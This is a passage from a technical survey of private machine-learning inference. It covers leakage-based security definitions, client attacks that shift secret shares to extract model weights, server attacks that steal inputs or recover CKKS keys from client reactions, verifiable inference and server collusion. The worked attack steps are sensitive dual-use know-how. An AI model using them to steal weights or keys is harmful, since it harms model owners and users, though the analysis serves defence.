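In this system, message sizes follow from μ, so they leak nothing beyond it. The designers had to ensure this when the parties choose a starting guess for an inverse square root, because the guess depends on which of eight ranges a hidden number falls into. The parties always make all seven comparisons and keep the results in shares. Stopping at the right range would save work, but the number of messages would then reveal the range.

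According to the theorem, the protocol securely realises F against one semi-honest party and reveals only μ, message sizes, the timing that follows from the schedule, and whether the run was aborted. The theorem assumes that CKKS hides what it encrypts, that the subprotocols on shares and the conversions between ciphertexts and shares have simulators, and that the parties have prepared valid random material that does not depend on their inputs. The proof uses the same ideas as the toy simulators and joins the components with the chain of imaginary runs described above. Zhu and colleagues exclude malicious behaviour, collusion and side channels.

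The theorem is useful because it specifies F and L exactly, but it assumes much of what is difficult to prove. For the client's side, the proof relies on the fact that every number the client decrypts carries a fresh, uniformly random mask. This protects the number, but the client also sees the rest of the ciphertext. In the conversion steps that Zhu and colleagues list, the server adds the mask to the ciphertext but does not add a fresh encryption. A complete proof would have to show that the rest of the ciphertext does not cause the kind of problem the 700 caused in the toy scheme. The theorem instead assumes that the conversions are secure, relying on *EncFormer* and earlier systems. A smaller gap is that the leakage includes the abort status, although the functionality has no step at which anyone could abort.

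### When a valid proof protects very little

Suppose the function outputs the server's weights, so f(W, x) = W for every x. A protocol in which the server sends W to the client is then perfectly secure, because Sim_C receives W as the output and can copy it into the simulated message. Sim_S has nothing to simulate because the client sends nothing.

The verdict is correct, since the trusted party would have revealed the weights too. The definition limits what a protocol reveals beyond the agreed output. Whether that output is safe to reveal is a separate decision. The toy neuron is close to this case because the permitted answers to (1, 0) and (0, −1) reveal both weights, which no protocol for this function can prevent.

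A definition that allows too much leakage can fail to protect the client's input from the server. If L is defined as x, the client's input, Sim_S receives x and can reproduce any message that contains it. A protocol that sends the prompt unencrypted then has a valid security proof. This is possible because designers are free to choose the functionality. Pullonen-Raudvere therefore recommends reading an ideal functionality as a specification of a protocol's flaws as well as its strengths, despite the word "ideal".

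Mixture-of-experts models provide a realistic example of the problem. In these models, a small gating network sends each token to one of several subnetworks called experts. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that current two-party protocols let the server multiply encrypted data by its own unencrypted weights. If the server applied only the chosen expert, it would see which expert each token activates, and that choice depends on the token. A designer could add the list of chosen experts to L, and the proof would remain valid because Sim_S would receive the list.

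Shen and colleagues instead hide the choice of expert from the server. The server multiplies each expert's weights by an encrypted number, which is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Adding up the results gives it the chosen expert's weights in encrypted form, which it can then use to run just that expert.

A reader can judge a leakage function by comparing its output on two inputs that the client would not want the server to tell apart. Under FESC's definition, two contracts of 2,048 tokens have the same metadata and message sizes regardless of their text. If L included the list of chosen experts, two prompts of equal length could have different leakage, and the definition would allow the server to tell them apart.

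## Clients that break the protocol

Most security proofs for private inference assume that the client sends exactly the messages the protocol prescribes. *EncFormer* assumes this of both parties, and Yang and colleagues prove security only against a semi-honest party chosen before the run begins. Such a proof covers only what an honest client sees, so it offers no protection against a client that sends something else, as Lindell's oblivious transfer example showed.

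A client that continues the protocol but alters its numbers is much more dangerous than one that stops responding. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, makes malicious behaviour look fairly harmless because its example is a party that refuses to transmit data, which prevents the run from finishing but does not expose private data.

### Why providers cannot count on honest clients

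*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) argues that a service has many clients, who have varying incentives and can behave arbitrarily. The paper's conference slides (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, *MUSE*) add that clients can easily remain anonymous. The server, by contrast, usually belongs to one known company. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) points out that cloud providers control access to their machines and would suffer publicly if caught cheating.

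A model owner who relies on a semi-honest proof has to trust every client to follow the protocol. If each of 10,000 clients were independently honest with probability 99.9%, the chance that all were honest would be about 1 in 22,000. One dishonest client may be enough to harm the owner. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick et al., 2024) describes a provider that sells credit scoring to online shops, and notes that a single malicious shop could threaten the whole business by learning about the model.

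### How a client can cancel the ReLU

For the weights (2, −1) and the input x = (1, 4), the toy neuron's linear result is 2 − 4 = −2. An honest run therefore returns 0, and the client learns only that the linear result was not positive.

Suppose the server's mask is 15. The client's share is then 47, because 15 + 47 = 62, which represents −2 modulo 64. The client adds 10 to its share and enters 57 in the ReLU step instead of 47. The hidden number is now 8, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The parties receive new shares of 8, say 30 for the server and 42 for the client. The client subtracts 10 from its share, leaving 32. When the server sends its share, 30, the client adds the two shares and gets 62, which represents −2.

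The same shift works for every linear result from −10 to 21. In that range ReLU has no effect, and the neuron returns a plain weighted sum of its inputs.

The server cannot detect the change, because its mask could have made the client's share any number from 0 to 63, and 57 is as plausible as 47. In a deeper network, the client encrypts its share and sends it back for the next linear layer, and the encryption that protects the client's input also hides the shift. The masks still work, so every intermediate number the client decrypts is as random as in an honest run. The weights leak through the final answer, which now comes from a different computation.

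### The MUSE attack

Lehmkuhl and colleagues used this trick to attack whole networks. Their targets included Delphi, Gazelle, MiniONN, CrypTFlow2, SecureML and EzPC, all semi-honest systems based on additive secret sharing. These systems evaluate a network layer by layer and leave both parties with shares after each layer, so the client can shift the hidden values each time. A user of an ordinary hosted model has no such access because they see only the final answer.

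Nonlinear layers make a network hard to copy from its answers, because without them it is a system of linear equations. Suppose the toy neuron feeds a second layer that multiplies its output by 3, so the network computes 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The client enters (0, 0) and adds 1 to its share after the ReLU. The answer is 3, which is the second layer's weight. The client then cancels the ReLU and enters (1, 0), which gives 6, and (0, 1), which gives −3. Dividing these answers by 3 gives the first layer's weights, 2 and −1, so three queries reveal all three weights.

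Honest queries can't determine a network's exact weights, because networks with different weights can give identical answers on every input. For example, 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) always equals ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂). *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) explains that such symmetries rule out exact extraction from an ordinary service, but not from an encrypted one whose client can shift the secret shares.

The MUSE attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier black-box extraction, which uses only honest answers. (In the slides, the lower figure is 24 and the baseline is a 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues.) The MUSE attack also recovered the exact weights rather than approximations, and its query count depended on the number of weights, not on the network's depth.

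Chen and Fan state that the attack takes 1/n queries per weight for a network with n classes. It relies on the service returning the raw score for each class, and each score supplies one equation. A ten-class network with a million weights would therefore take about 100,000 queries.

### Extraction from class labels alone

Chen and Fan showed that the attack still works in a hybrid protocol when the provider returns only the winning class. Their client first looks for a tie between two classes by taking two shifts that produce different labels and repeatedly halving the gap between them until a tiny change flips the label. Almost any disturbance in an earlier layer will then break the tie, so the client can use the label to detect such disturbances.

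The client then tests one ReLU at a time. If the hidden number is −2, adding 1 or 2 before the ReLU leaves the output at 0. Adding 3 makes the output 1 and breaks the tie, so the client learns that the number was −2.

To find a hidden positive number, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. If the number is 1, subtracting and restoring 1 still gives 1, but doing the same with 2 gives ReLU(−1) + 2 = 2. This change breaks the tie, so the client learns that the number was 1.

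Once the client knows that (1, 4) gives −2 and (3, 5) gives 1, it can solve two equations for the neuron's weights. Most of the shifts cancel out before they reach later layers, so numerical errors do not build up with depth. On ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, the attack needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. This is far more queries than the MUSE attack needs when the client can see scores. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so copying all of them could take hundreds of millions of queries.

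### Client-malicious security

Lehmkuhl and colleagues introduced client-malicious security, which means security against a malicious client and a semi-honest server. It applies the earlier semi-honest definition to the server and the earlier malicious definition, with abort, to the client. A simulator that sends the trusted party a single input must therefore be able to reproduce whatever a cheating client obtains.

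The attack on the toy neuron fails this test. The client obtained −2, but the trusted party cannot return −2 for any input, because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Some semi-honest protocols already limit a cheating party to adding errors to hidden values. Brüggemann and colleagues warn that this limit does not stop a malicious client from learning the weights, because the MUSE attack requires only the ability to add errors.

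### How authenticated shares expose a shift

The protocol can tag each hidden value so that the client cannot change the value without invalidating its tag. The server draws a secret key μ, and for every hidden value v the parties hold shares of both v and its tag μ·v. The tag is called a message authentication code (MAC), and the shares of v and its tag are together called authenticated shares.

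With μ = 11, the tag of −2 is −22, or 42 modulo 64. The server's share of the tag might be 20 and the client's 22. If the client enters 57 instead of 47, the ReLU step works on 8, whose correct tag is 88, or 24 modulo 64, but the tag shares still add up to 42. To repair the mismatch, the client would have to add 10μ to its tag share, but it does not know μ.

The parties must make this comparison without revealing v. In *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026), the nonlinear step computes fresh shares of μ times whatever value the parties entered. If the client was honest, this product equals the tag from the previous linear layer, so their difference is zero. The protocol uses a similar difference to check the value that goes into the next linear layer.

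At the end of the run, the server draws random multipliers, and each party uses them to compute a weighted sum of its shares of all the differences. The client sends its sum to the server. If the two sums do not cancel, the server aborts. Otherwise, it sends its share of the answer to the client. Before that last message, the client has seen only random-looking numbers, so a client that fails the check gets no answer.

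The modulus affects how easy a tag is to forge. For a prime modulus p, a client that shifts a single value has to guess the matching correction to its tag, and has a 1/p chance of being right. SIMC, a system discussed below, typically uses a 44-bit prime, which makes this chance about 1 in 17 trillion. The check is much weaker modulo 64. Adding 32 to a value changes its correct tag by 32μ, which is 0 modulo 64 whenever the key μ is even, so the shift would go undetected for half of all keys.

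CRISP works modulo a power of two and has the same problem. Fang and colleagues propose a known fix, which adds s bits to the modulus and reduces the chance of successful cheating to 2⁻ˢ. But all their experiments used 32-bit numbers, so the reported performance figures do not seem to account for a larger modulus.

Tags alone do not cover all the data the client supplies. In MUSE, the client evaluates each ReLU with a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that it can run only with the labels (random strings) that match its input bits. The client would normally get these labels by oblivious transfer, which cannot check whether the bits belong to its true share. MUSE replaces this step with a protocol that releases usable labels only if the share is valid. CRISP also requires the client to prove that it knows the contents of each ciphertext it sends.

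### What the protection costs

Percentages and speed-ups from this line of work are easy to misread, because each paper measures itself against a different system.

| System | Baseline | Running time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, online phase | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower | 1.4 times as much |
| MUSE, overall | Earlier protocols secure against malicious clients | 13.4 to 21 times faster | 2 to 3.6 times less |
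| SIMC | MUSE | Up to 11.4 times faster | 23 to 29 times less |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster | At least 1.3 times less in nonlinear layers |
| CRISP | SIMC | Up to 43% less | Up to 94% less |

Preprocessing can take place before the client has an input, and the online phase begins once it has one. MUSE's online overhead is modest, but most of its extra work is in preprocessing. According to the slides, preprocessing took about 2.2 times as long as in Delphi, the semi-honest system on which MUSE builds, and needed about 20 times the communication. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts MUSE's costs at no less than 15 times Delphi's, which is closer to the slides' figure for communication than to their figure for running time.

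Almost 99% of MUSE's communication came from the nonlinear layers. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) focused on those layers in *SIMC* and used the garbled circuit's output labels to deliver the tags. They tested SIMC on MUSE's two benchmarks, small image networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and reported that it outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. Protocols that are secure against malicious clients therefore need not be slower than semi-honest ones, at least on small networks.

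CRISP replaces the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function between the parties instead of a value. Its headline savings of 94% in communication and 43% in latency match its results for the online phase, but they come from different networks. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, communication fell by 94%, from 2,244 to 136 megabytes, and latency fell by 35%, from 34.5 to 22.4 seconds. On the two-layer MNIST network, communication fell by 72% and latency by 43%.

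Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC, not SIMC 2.0. CRISP was about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as SIMC in the online phase, a smaller gain than Xu and colleagues reported for SIMC 2.0. Because the networks and machines differed, these results do not establish whether CRISP or SIMC 2.0 is faster.

CRISP's savings also depend on correctly generated setup material. Fang and colleagues suggest having a semi-trusted dealer or a trusted third party generate it, but either option adds a party to trust. They also suggest a two-party setup secure against malicious behaviour, which adds work.

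A security proof against malicious clients may not cover the system as built. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC could leak the inputs and outputs of its nonlinear layers if developers combined it with reusable garbled circuits, an optimisation outside its security proof. A client could then recover a layer's weights by linear regression. CRISP drops a check against selective failure, in which a cheater learns from whether a run aborts. Fang and colleagues argue that the check is unnecessary because a layer's weights are very unlikely to all be zero, but their argument concerns typical networks and does not prove this for all networks. The published code for MUSE, mc2-project's *Muse*, carries a warning that several components needed for full security are incomplete.

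For now, larger models need other designs. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, which protects inference on the language models BERT and GPT-2 against malicious behaviour but divides the work among three parties. Brüggemann and colleagues also add a third party, a semi-honest helper server. Their design uses 14 to 60 times less communication than SIMC but requires a new assumption about which parties collude.

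### Can providers limit or ban suspicious clients?

A provider could keep a more efficient semi-honest protocol and limit the number of queries per client. Almost any limit would hinder an attacker who sees only labels and needs hundreds of millions of queries. The MUSE attack is harder to contain, because a limit that made black-box extraction take 312 days could, in the worst case, let the MUSE attack finish in one day. Anonymous clients can also open more accounts and pool what they learn. Chen and Fan's method extracts each layer independently, so an attacker who runs out of queries may still have extracted part of the model.

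A more basic problem with bans is that the server in a semi-honest protocol has no evidence of cheating, since a shifted share looks like any other. It can act only on the number and timing of queries, and an honest client such as a busy hospital may produce the same pattern. Authenticated shares provide some evidence, because a failed check shows that something in the run was wrong. Limits and bans are therefore more useful alongside client-malicious security than as a replacement for it.

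### The inputs a client may still choose

Under client-malicious security, the client must use the same input throughout a run, but it can choose any input. In their proof, Fang and colleagues let a malicious client replace its input with another. The trusted party would accept that input too, so the substitution does not count as an attack. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) also places attacks based on inference results outside the definition. Black-box extraction from honest answers remains possible for the same reason.

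Xue and colleagues show that a client can also use this freedom to steer the prediction rather than steal the weights. In their example, someone without administrator rights tries to make a private face-recognition system identify them as an administrator. The attack breaks an image into frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine detail. Starting with the coarsest, it adds or subtracts a pattern and keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls. The changes start large and become smaller. The attack took 3 to 8 times fewer queries than the best black-box attacks on plaintext inference.

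The attack by Xue and colleagues needs only chosen inputs and the returned scores and alters no protocol messages, so the same search would work on an unencrypted service that returned scores. They conclude that semi-honest private inference makes manipulation easier. Some of the gain may come from their better search, and some from the simplified networks that encrypted inference uses. Authenticated shares would not prevent this attack, because every share the client sends is correct.

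RobPI, the defence proposed by Xue and colleagues, adds noise to the scores and to the layer before them, which misleads the attacker about which changes help. It reduced the attack's success rate by about 92% and raised the number of queries needed more than tenfold. Xue and colleagues call this security against malicious clients, but it is a different guarantee from client-malicious security. A client can repeat each query and average out much of the noise, so the defence slows manipulation without ruling it out.

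## Servers that break the protocol

A malicious server can give the client a wrong answer or break the protocol to learn the client's input. Either can happen without the other, and a defence against wrong answers may not protect the input.

### Wrong answers in valid ciphertexts

Encryption hides what a ciphertext contains but does not show how the server produced it. In the toy scheme, where the key is 7, the pair (0, 144) decrypts to 144 − 7·0 = 144, which is 9 after dividing by 16. The server can send this pair without knowing the key or running the neuron, and the client would accept 9 as its answer instead of 1. The server could also apply the weights (1, 1) and return a properly computed encryption of 8. In both cases the input stays secret because the server sees only the ciphertexts an honest server would see.

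The usual motive for such cheating is to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists shortcuts a commercial provider could take, such as running a smaller model, storing the weights in fewer bits, skipping layers, cutting off part of a long prompt or replaying an old answer to a similar request.

The correctness condition given earlier covers only honest runs. Against a malicious server, the client needs to get either f(W, x) or a warning, where W is the weights it was promised. The usual definition does not guarantee that W is the promised weights, because in its ideal world a malicious server may give the trusted party any W, just as a malicious client may give it any x. A provider can therefore substitute a cheaper model even under a protocol that is fully secure against malicious servers. To prevent this, the provider can publish a commitment, which is a short value that fixes the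 weights in advance without revealing them. The protocol can then ensure that each answer is computed with the committed weights.

### Stealing the input while answering correctly

*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server can steal hidden values from semi-honest hybrid protocols without corrupting the answer. In Delphi, the server prepares a garbled circuit for each ReLU. The circuit computes the ReLU's output minus a random number chosen by the client, and the server receives the result as its new share. In the earlier example, the client's number was 40, so the server should get 1 − 40, which is 25 modulo 64.

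A malicious server can supply the label for zero for every bit of the client's number, even the bits that are 1. The circuit then subtracts 0 instead of 40, and the server gets the hidden value, 1. If the only remaining layer multiplies by 3, the server can work out the final answer, 3, by itself. It runs that layer with a weight of 0 instead of 3, which leaves the two parties with shares of 0, and adds 3 to its own share. The client adds the shares and gets the correct answer.

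CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah use oblivious transfer for their nonlinear layers, and the server sometimes acts as the receiver. In that role, the server can obtain both of the sender's values, as in Lindell's example. Like the previous attack, this does not change the result, so checking the answers cannot detect either one.

### How a client's reaction gives away secrets

In the simplest encrypted protocols, the client sends ciphertexts, gets one back and has no further contact with the server about that query. A malicious server can corrupt the answer but learns nothing from doing so unless it can see how the client reacts.

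In a reaction attack, the server returns a modified result and observes whether the client accepts it, reports an error or sends the query again. Suppose the client of the toy neuron expects answers between −10 and 10 and retries if it gets anything else. The server takes the ciphertext of the client's first input, (500, 478), adds 7 under encryption and returns it as the answer. The client decrypts 10 and accepts. On another query, the server adds 8 to the same ciphertext, and the client decrypts 11 and retries. From these two reactions, the server learns that the input was 3. A server that initially knew only that the input was between 0 and 10 could find it in at most four reactions by halving the range each time.

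The secret key is a better target because it decrypts every ciphertext the server has stored. In schemes of this type, a public encryption key is essentially an encryption of zero, such as (500, 430) in the toy scheme. Subtracting 16 from the first number gives (484, 430), which decrypts to 7, the secret key. The server can do this subtraction without knowing the key, and can then find the 7 by the same method it used for the 3.

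Earlier attacks of this kind targeted other schemes. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes one where the server disturbed stored ciphertexts until the client reported decryption errors. The server recovered the full key after 19,838 client queries for TFHE and 7,565 for FHEW, two schemes that encrypt individual bits.

### The October 2026 attack on CKKS

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) extends reaction attacks to CKKS. The attacking server may return any ciphertext and learns one bit each time, namely whether all the values the client decrypted were within the expected range. It never sees a decrypted value, does not influence how the client generates its keys and uses no physical side channels.

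The server also needs the client's public encryption key and the evaluation keys for a coefficient-to-slot transform. Not every CKKS system publishes these evaluation keys, but systems that use bootstrapping usually do.

The attack begins with the subtraction shown above, which turns the public key into an encryption of the secret key. A real CKKS key has thousands of coefficients, each usually −1, 0 or 1, and decoding would mix them. The server therefore applies the coefficient-to-slot transform, which puts each coefficient in its own position in a ciphertext. It then erases every position except one and multiplies that one by 4.

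If the client accepts only values between −1 and 1, it accepts the result when the coefficient is 0 and rejects it when the coefficient is 1 or −1, because the value is then 4 or −4. For each nonzero coefficient, the server subtracts 4 from the encrypted value and sends the result as a second ciphertext. The client accepts this ciphertext if the coefficient is 1, because the value is 0, and rejects it if the coefficient is −1, because the value is −8.

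A key with N coefficients therefore takes at most 2N queries. Many systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all coefficients are zero. These take far fewer queries because the server can test many positions at once and narrow down only the groups that the client rejects. It then finds the signs from the public key without further queries.

| Coefficients in the key | Nonzero coefficients | Average number of queries |
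|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | About two thirds | About 6,830 |
| 16,384 | About two thirds | 27,313 |
| 65,536 | About two thirds | About 109,200 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 338 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,801 |

Bian and colleagues tested five parameter sets for ordinary keys in Lattigo, a widely used library, and recovered the key in every run. The sets with 16,384 and 65,536 coefficients meet the standard 128-bit security level. The attack took about 30 seconds for the smallest keys and 142 minutes for one of the largest sets.

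These times come from a simulated client that answers immediately. A real client that sent 100 queries a day would take about three years to supply 109,200 reactions, but only 18 days to supply 1,801. It would also have to tolerate rejections in about 60% of queries when the attack is on an ordinary key. The server can make the other queries look normal by adding its test to an honestly computed result. It also re-randomises every ciphertext, so the client cannot detect the attack by looking for repeats.

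In this attack, the server makes up its own ciphertexts and does not break the encryption itself. IND-CPA-D covers attackers who see decryptions of honestly computed ciphertexts, so a proof that a CKKS system meets it does not protect against this attack. IND-CVA fits this case because it covers attackers who may submit any ciphertext and learn whether it is valid.

The best defence that Bian and colleagues propose is for the client to behave the same way towards the server whether or not the result passes its check. A client that cannot do this should limit its reactions per key and watch for an unusual number of rejections. Noise flooding does not help, because noise large enough to hide a value of 4 would also push honest results out of range.

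### Hidden test queries

A client can catch wrong answers by mixing in queries whose answers it already knows. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) does this on top of an ordinary semi-honest protocol. The client makes B copies of each of its R queries, adds T public samples with known labels and shuffles everything. It accepts the results only if the model is accurate enough on the public samples and all copies of each query get the same answer.

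To slip in a wrong answer, the server has to change all copies of a query and nothing else. With one query, two copies and two public samples, it must pick the right two of four items, and there are six ways to pick two. In general, if T is at least B, its chance of success is at most

R / C(RB + T, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 512 queries, five copies of each and 100 public samples keep this chance below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The client then runs 2,660 inferences, or 5.2 per query. A client with only eight queries needs eight copies of each, or 20.5 inferences per query.

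Dong and colleagues report that Fusion was 1.18 times faster than the semi-honest CrypTFlow2 on a large image network over a slow connection. This comparison makes Fusion look more efficient than it is, because they built Fusion on Cheetah, which is faster than CrypTFlow2, and Fusion has to run Cheetah about five times per query.

Fusion assumes that the client can get public samples of the same type as its own queries. Dong and colleagues consider this reasonable even for medical data, because large public collections exist. But the server can get the same samples and train a model on them that takes less compute to run than the promised one. That model could pass the accuracy check and, if the server used it throughout, would give consistent answers to the copies. Even with samples the server has not seen, the check shows only that the model is accurate enough, so Fusion does not prove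 that the server used the promised weights.

Fusion's privacy is a bigger problem because its security proof treats the underlying semi-honest protocol as a trusted party, even though the server is malicious. Chen and colleagues point out that a malicious server can steal the inputs from such a protocol and still answer every query correctly.

A client can rarely check a language model's output against a single correct answer. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) instead hide three test tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt. The model processes these tokens separately from the rest, and the client compares their scores with a list that a trusted party computed in advance. A match is strong statistical evidence that the server used the promised weights on the test tokens, provided the weights are public.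 On the paper's distance measure, honest GPU runs of the same tokens with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9, while one further training step produced a difference of at least 471.

The server could still skip some of the other tokens. If it leaves out one random token from a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it passes about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which adds a secret signal to every ordinary token and checks that the signal comes back. The client reads each token's signal correctly about 99% of the time. Their formula multiplies this accuracy over all positions, so an honest server would fail on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. The client would have to read the signals much more accurately for the second version to be useful for long prompts.

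### Proofs of correct computation

A server can also attach a proof that it computed the answer from the committed weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client can check it without learning the weights. If the client also knows that the commitment belongs to the promised model, the proof shows that the server used that model. In Conan, the server also proves that the committed model is accurate on test data chosen by the client.

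Most such proofs don't hide the client's input from the server, because the server has to know what it is computing on. They also take a lot of computation. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, which took 58.8 seconds to prove one token from a 400-billion-parameter model and about 21 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) reports reducing proving time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64 compared with an earlier system, zkLLM, but part of the gain comes from faster hardware, and Sable's proofs do not hide the weights.

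Song reduces the work of proving by checking only a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass the check. Lowering that share to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

Maverick uses a simpler check that works when the weights are public. Suppose the server multiplies the input (3, 5) by a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), and returns (1, 8). The client picks random numbers, say 4 and 3, and combines the rows into 4·(2, −1) + 3·(1, 1) = (11, −1). Multiplying this combined row by the input gives 33 − 5 = 28, which matches the same combination of the server's results, 4·1 + 3·8. If the server had returned (1, 9), the combined results would be 31 and the check would fail. Combining whole rows would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so Maverick encodes the matrix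 in advance, and the client needs only a few rows of the encoded version.

Maverick's client can hide its input by masking each vector before sending it and doing the nonlinear steps itself. The client also gets proof that the server used the promised weights, but each multiplication needs a round of messages, so this mode is practical only over a very fast connection.

For homomorphic encryption, the server can prove that a returned ciphertext came from running the agreed function on the client's own ciphertexts. The client must check the proof before decrypting, as in the document search system from *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026). Checking first also stops reaction attacks, because a made-up ciphertext fails the check whatever the key is, so the server learns nothing from the rejection. If the proof refers to committed weights,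 it also shows that the server used the promised model. Bian and colleagues consider this defence principled but too slow for most deployments.

*HE-OFT* (2026) shows why such a measure is necessary when several clients hold shares of a key and decrypt together. An honest client should refuse to help decrypt a ciphertext that the server has chosen for its own purposes, but it cannot recognise one because encryption also hides the contents from each client.

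### Abort, fairness and guaranteed output

A protocol that is secure with abort against malicious servers protects the client's input and gives the client either a correct answer or none. Conan does this by giving the server's values tags that only the client can check, much as MUSE does against malicious clients. It also starts from weights the server has committed to, so it proves that the server used them. General protocols such as SPDZ do not prove this, because they accept any weights the server enters. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Conan was 67 times faster than Overdrive, a protocol of the SPDZ type. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested Conan on language models.

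Fairness means that if the dishonest party gets its output, the honest party gets its output too. The server gets no output in ordinary inference, so fairness would matter mainly if the protocol also handled payment. A server could then take the money and stop before the client gets its result.

Guaranteed output is stronger than fairness: the client gets its answer whatever the dishonest parties do. This requires several servers with an honest majority, because a single server can always switch itself off. Dong and colleagues mention designs with three or four servers that achieve it, as long as too many do not collude with one another or with a client. Neither property guarantees anything about the weights unless the protocol also ties the weights to a commitment.

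### Is a provider's reputation enough?

The reputational argument for assuming a semi-honest server works only if someone is likely to catch a company that cheats. Song notes that clients cannot detect the usual shortcuts from the text alone when the provider uses them only occasionally. The input theft that Chen and colleagues describe does not change the answers.

The argument also assumes that the company controls its own machines. An intruder or a dishonest employee does not share the company's concern for its reputation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gives insider tampering as a reason for developers themselves to want verifiable inference, and mentions that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Reputation is an even weaker deterrent in the open computing markets that Pal and colleagues consider, where anyone with spare hardware can offer to run a model and few buyers check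 the provider's identity.

Concern for its reputation can be enough to deter a provider from cheating when the provider is well known, the main risk is a wrong answer, and clients can check some answers, for example by running a public model themselves. This argument is most convincing for encrypted inference in which the server never sees how the client reacts to the answer and so cannot learn the input by cheating.

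## Two-server and outsourced inference

When a model owner rents someone else's machine, or a client splits its input between two servers, the security guarantee depends on which parties might collude.

### Which coalition recovers the secret

A corruption threshold is the largest number of parties that an attacker can control without breaking the guarantee. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of secret sharing. Any t shareholders can recover the secret and any t − 1 learn nothing about it, so the corruption threshold is t − 1.

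With two servers, the threat model allows one to be corrupt. If the client sends 20 to server A and 47 to server B, as in the earlier example, the servers can recover the client's value, 3, only by combining their shares. If the model owner has split its weights between the same servers, they can recover the weights in the same way. A client that colludes with only one server gets one share of each weight, which is useless by itself.

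Three-server protocols often assume an honest majority, meaning fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. The client splits 47 again, into 30 and 17, so that 3 = 20 + 30 + 17 modulo 64, and gives each server a different pair of the three pieces. Any two servers together therefore have all three. This overlap lets the servers multiply two secrets without Beaver triples, because the multiplication produces nine products of pieces, and for each product some server holds both pieces.

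With a dishonest majority, all but one of the parties may be corrupt. The client can guard against this by giving each server only one piece, so that recovering the value 3 requires all three servers.

Adding a third server does not necessarily make collusion harder. If an attacker breaks into each server independently with probability 1%, the chance of breaking into both of two servers is 0.01%, but the chance of breaking into at least two of three is about 0.03%.

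A dealer supplies random numbers to the other parties and never sees the input. Suppose two servers hold shares of 3 and need to multiply it by another secret. The dealer draws a = 20 for the Beaver triple, and the servers reveal 3 − a to each other, which is 47 modulo 64. The dealer has 20 and both servers have 47, so the dealer and either server can recover 3 by combining their values.

| Setting | Who holds what | Coalitions that recover 3 |
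|---|---|---|
| Two servers | A: 20; B: 47 | A and B |
| Three servers, honest majority | A: 20, 30; B: 30, 17; C: 17, 20 | Any two servers |
| Three servers, dishonest majority | A: 20; B: 30; C: 17 | Only all three |
| Two servers and a dealer | Dealer: 20; A and B: 47 and a share of 3 each | A and B, or the dealer and either server |

### What keeps two servers apart

The non-collusion assumption is that no coalition large enough to recover the secrets will form. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a design for running decision trees on two servers, treats this assumption as inherent in two-server protocols, because anyone who holds both shares of an input can reconstruct it.

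*P²RAG* (2026), which describes a private document search service, defends the non-collusion assumption with the common argument that collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and that attackers who break into separate systems may be unable to coordinate. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition design, argues that rival cloud companies would not collude because it would leave evidence with a competitor.

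These arguments mostly concern two companies deciding whether to cooperate, but one party can obtain both shares without any such decision. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that secret sharing cannot protect against a single entity that controls t shareholders, since it does not need to collude with anyone. A parent company that owns both operators or an administrator with access to both machines would be such an entity. If two independent companies rent their servers from the same cloud host, the host may be able to read both shares from memory.

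A common software supplier creates a similar problem. In *Synopsis* (2025), a system for finding trends in donated text messages, one organisation controls all the code. Its server subsidiaries could together change that code to gain access to future messages. *Synopsis* still uses a protocol secure against malicious parties, because it alerts someone in the system if a run goes wrong. A common hardware supplier is also a risk, and *P²RAG* mentions that Signal uses enclaves from different platforms to avoid trusting one manufacturer.

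A court order against one operator yields only that operator's share. A court with authority over both can demand both shares, even if the operators would never have agreed to collude. Placing the servers in different countries makes this harder, though courts can cooperate across borders. Deleting shares after each query helps more, because an operator cannot hand over deleted shares. Deletion also protects against thieves who break into the two servers months apart. An order to keep future shares would remove this protection.

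Operators could also try to hand over false shares. *Deniable Secret Sharing* (Canetti, Damgård and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for making false shares that fit a chosen false secret. The method needs at least t shareholders to cooperate in the deception, and whoever demands the shares must see fewer than t real ones. The paper also proves that a minority of shareholders cannot hide the deception from someone who sees a full set of shares. In the three-server example, if C reports 18 instead of 17, the false value won't match B's copy.

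### Why collusion leaves no trace

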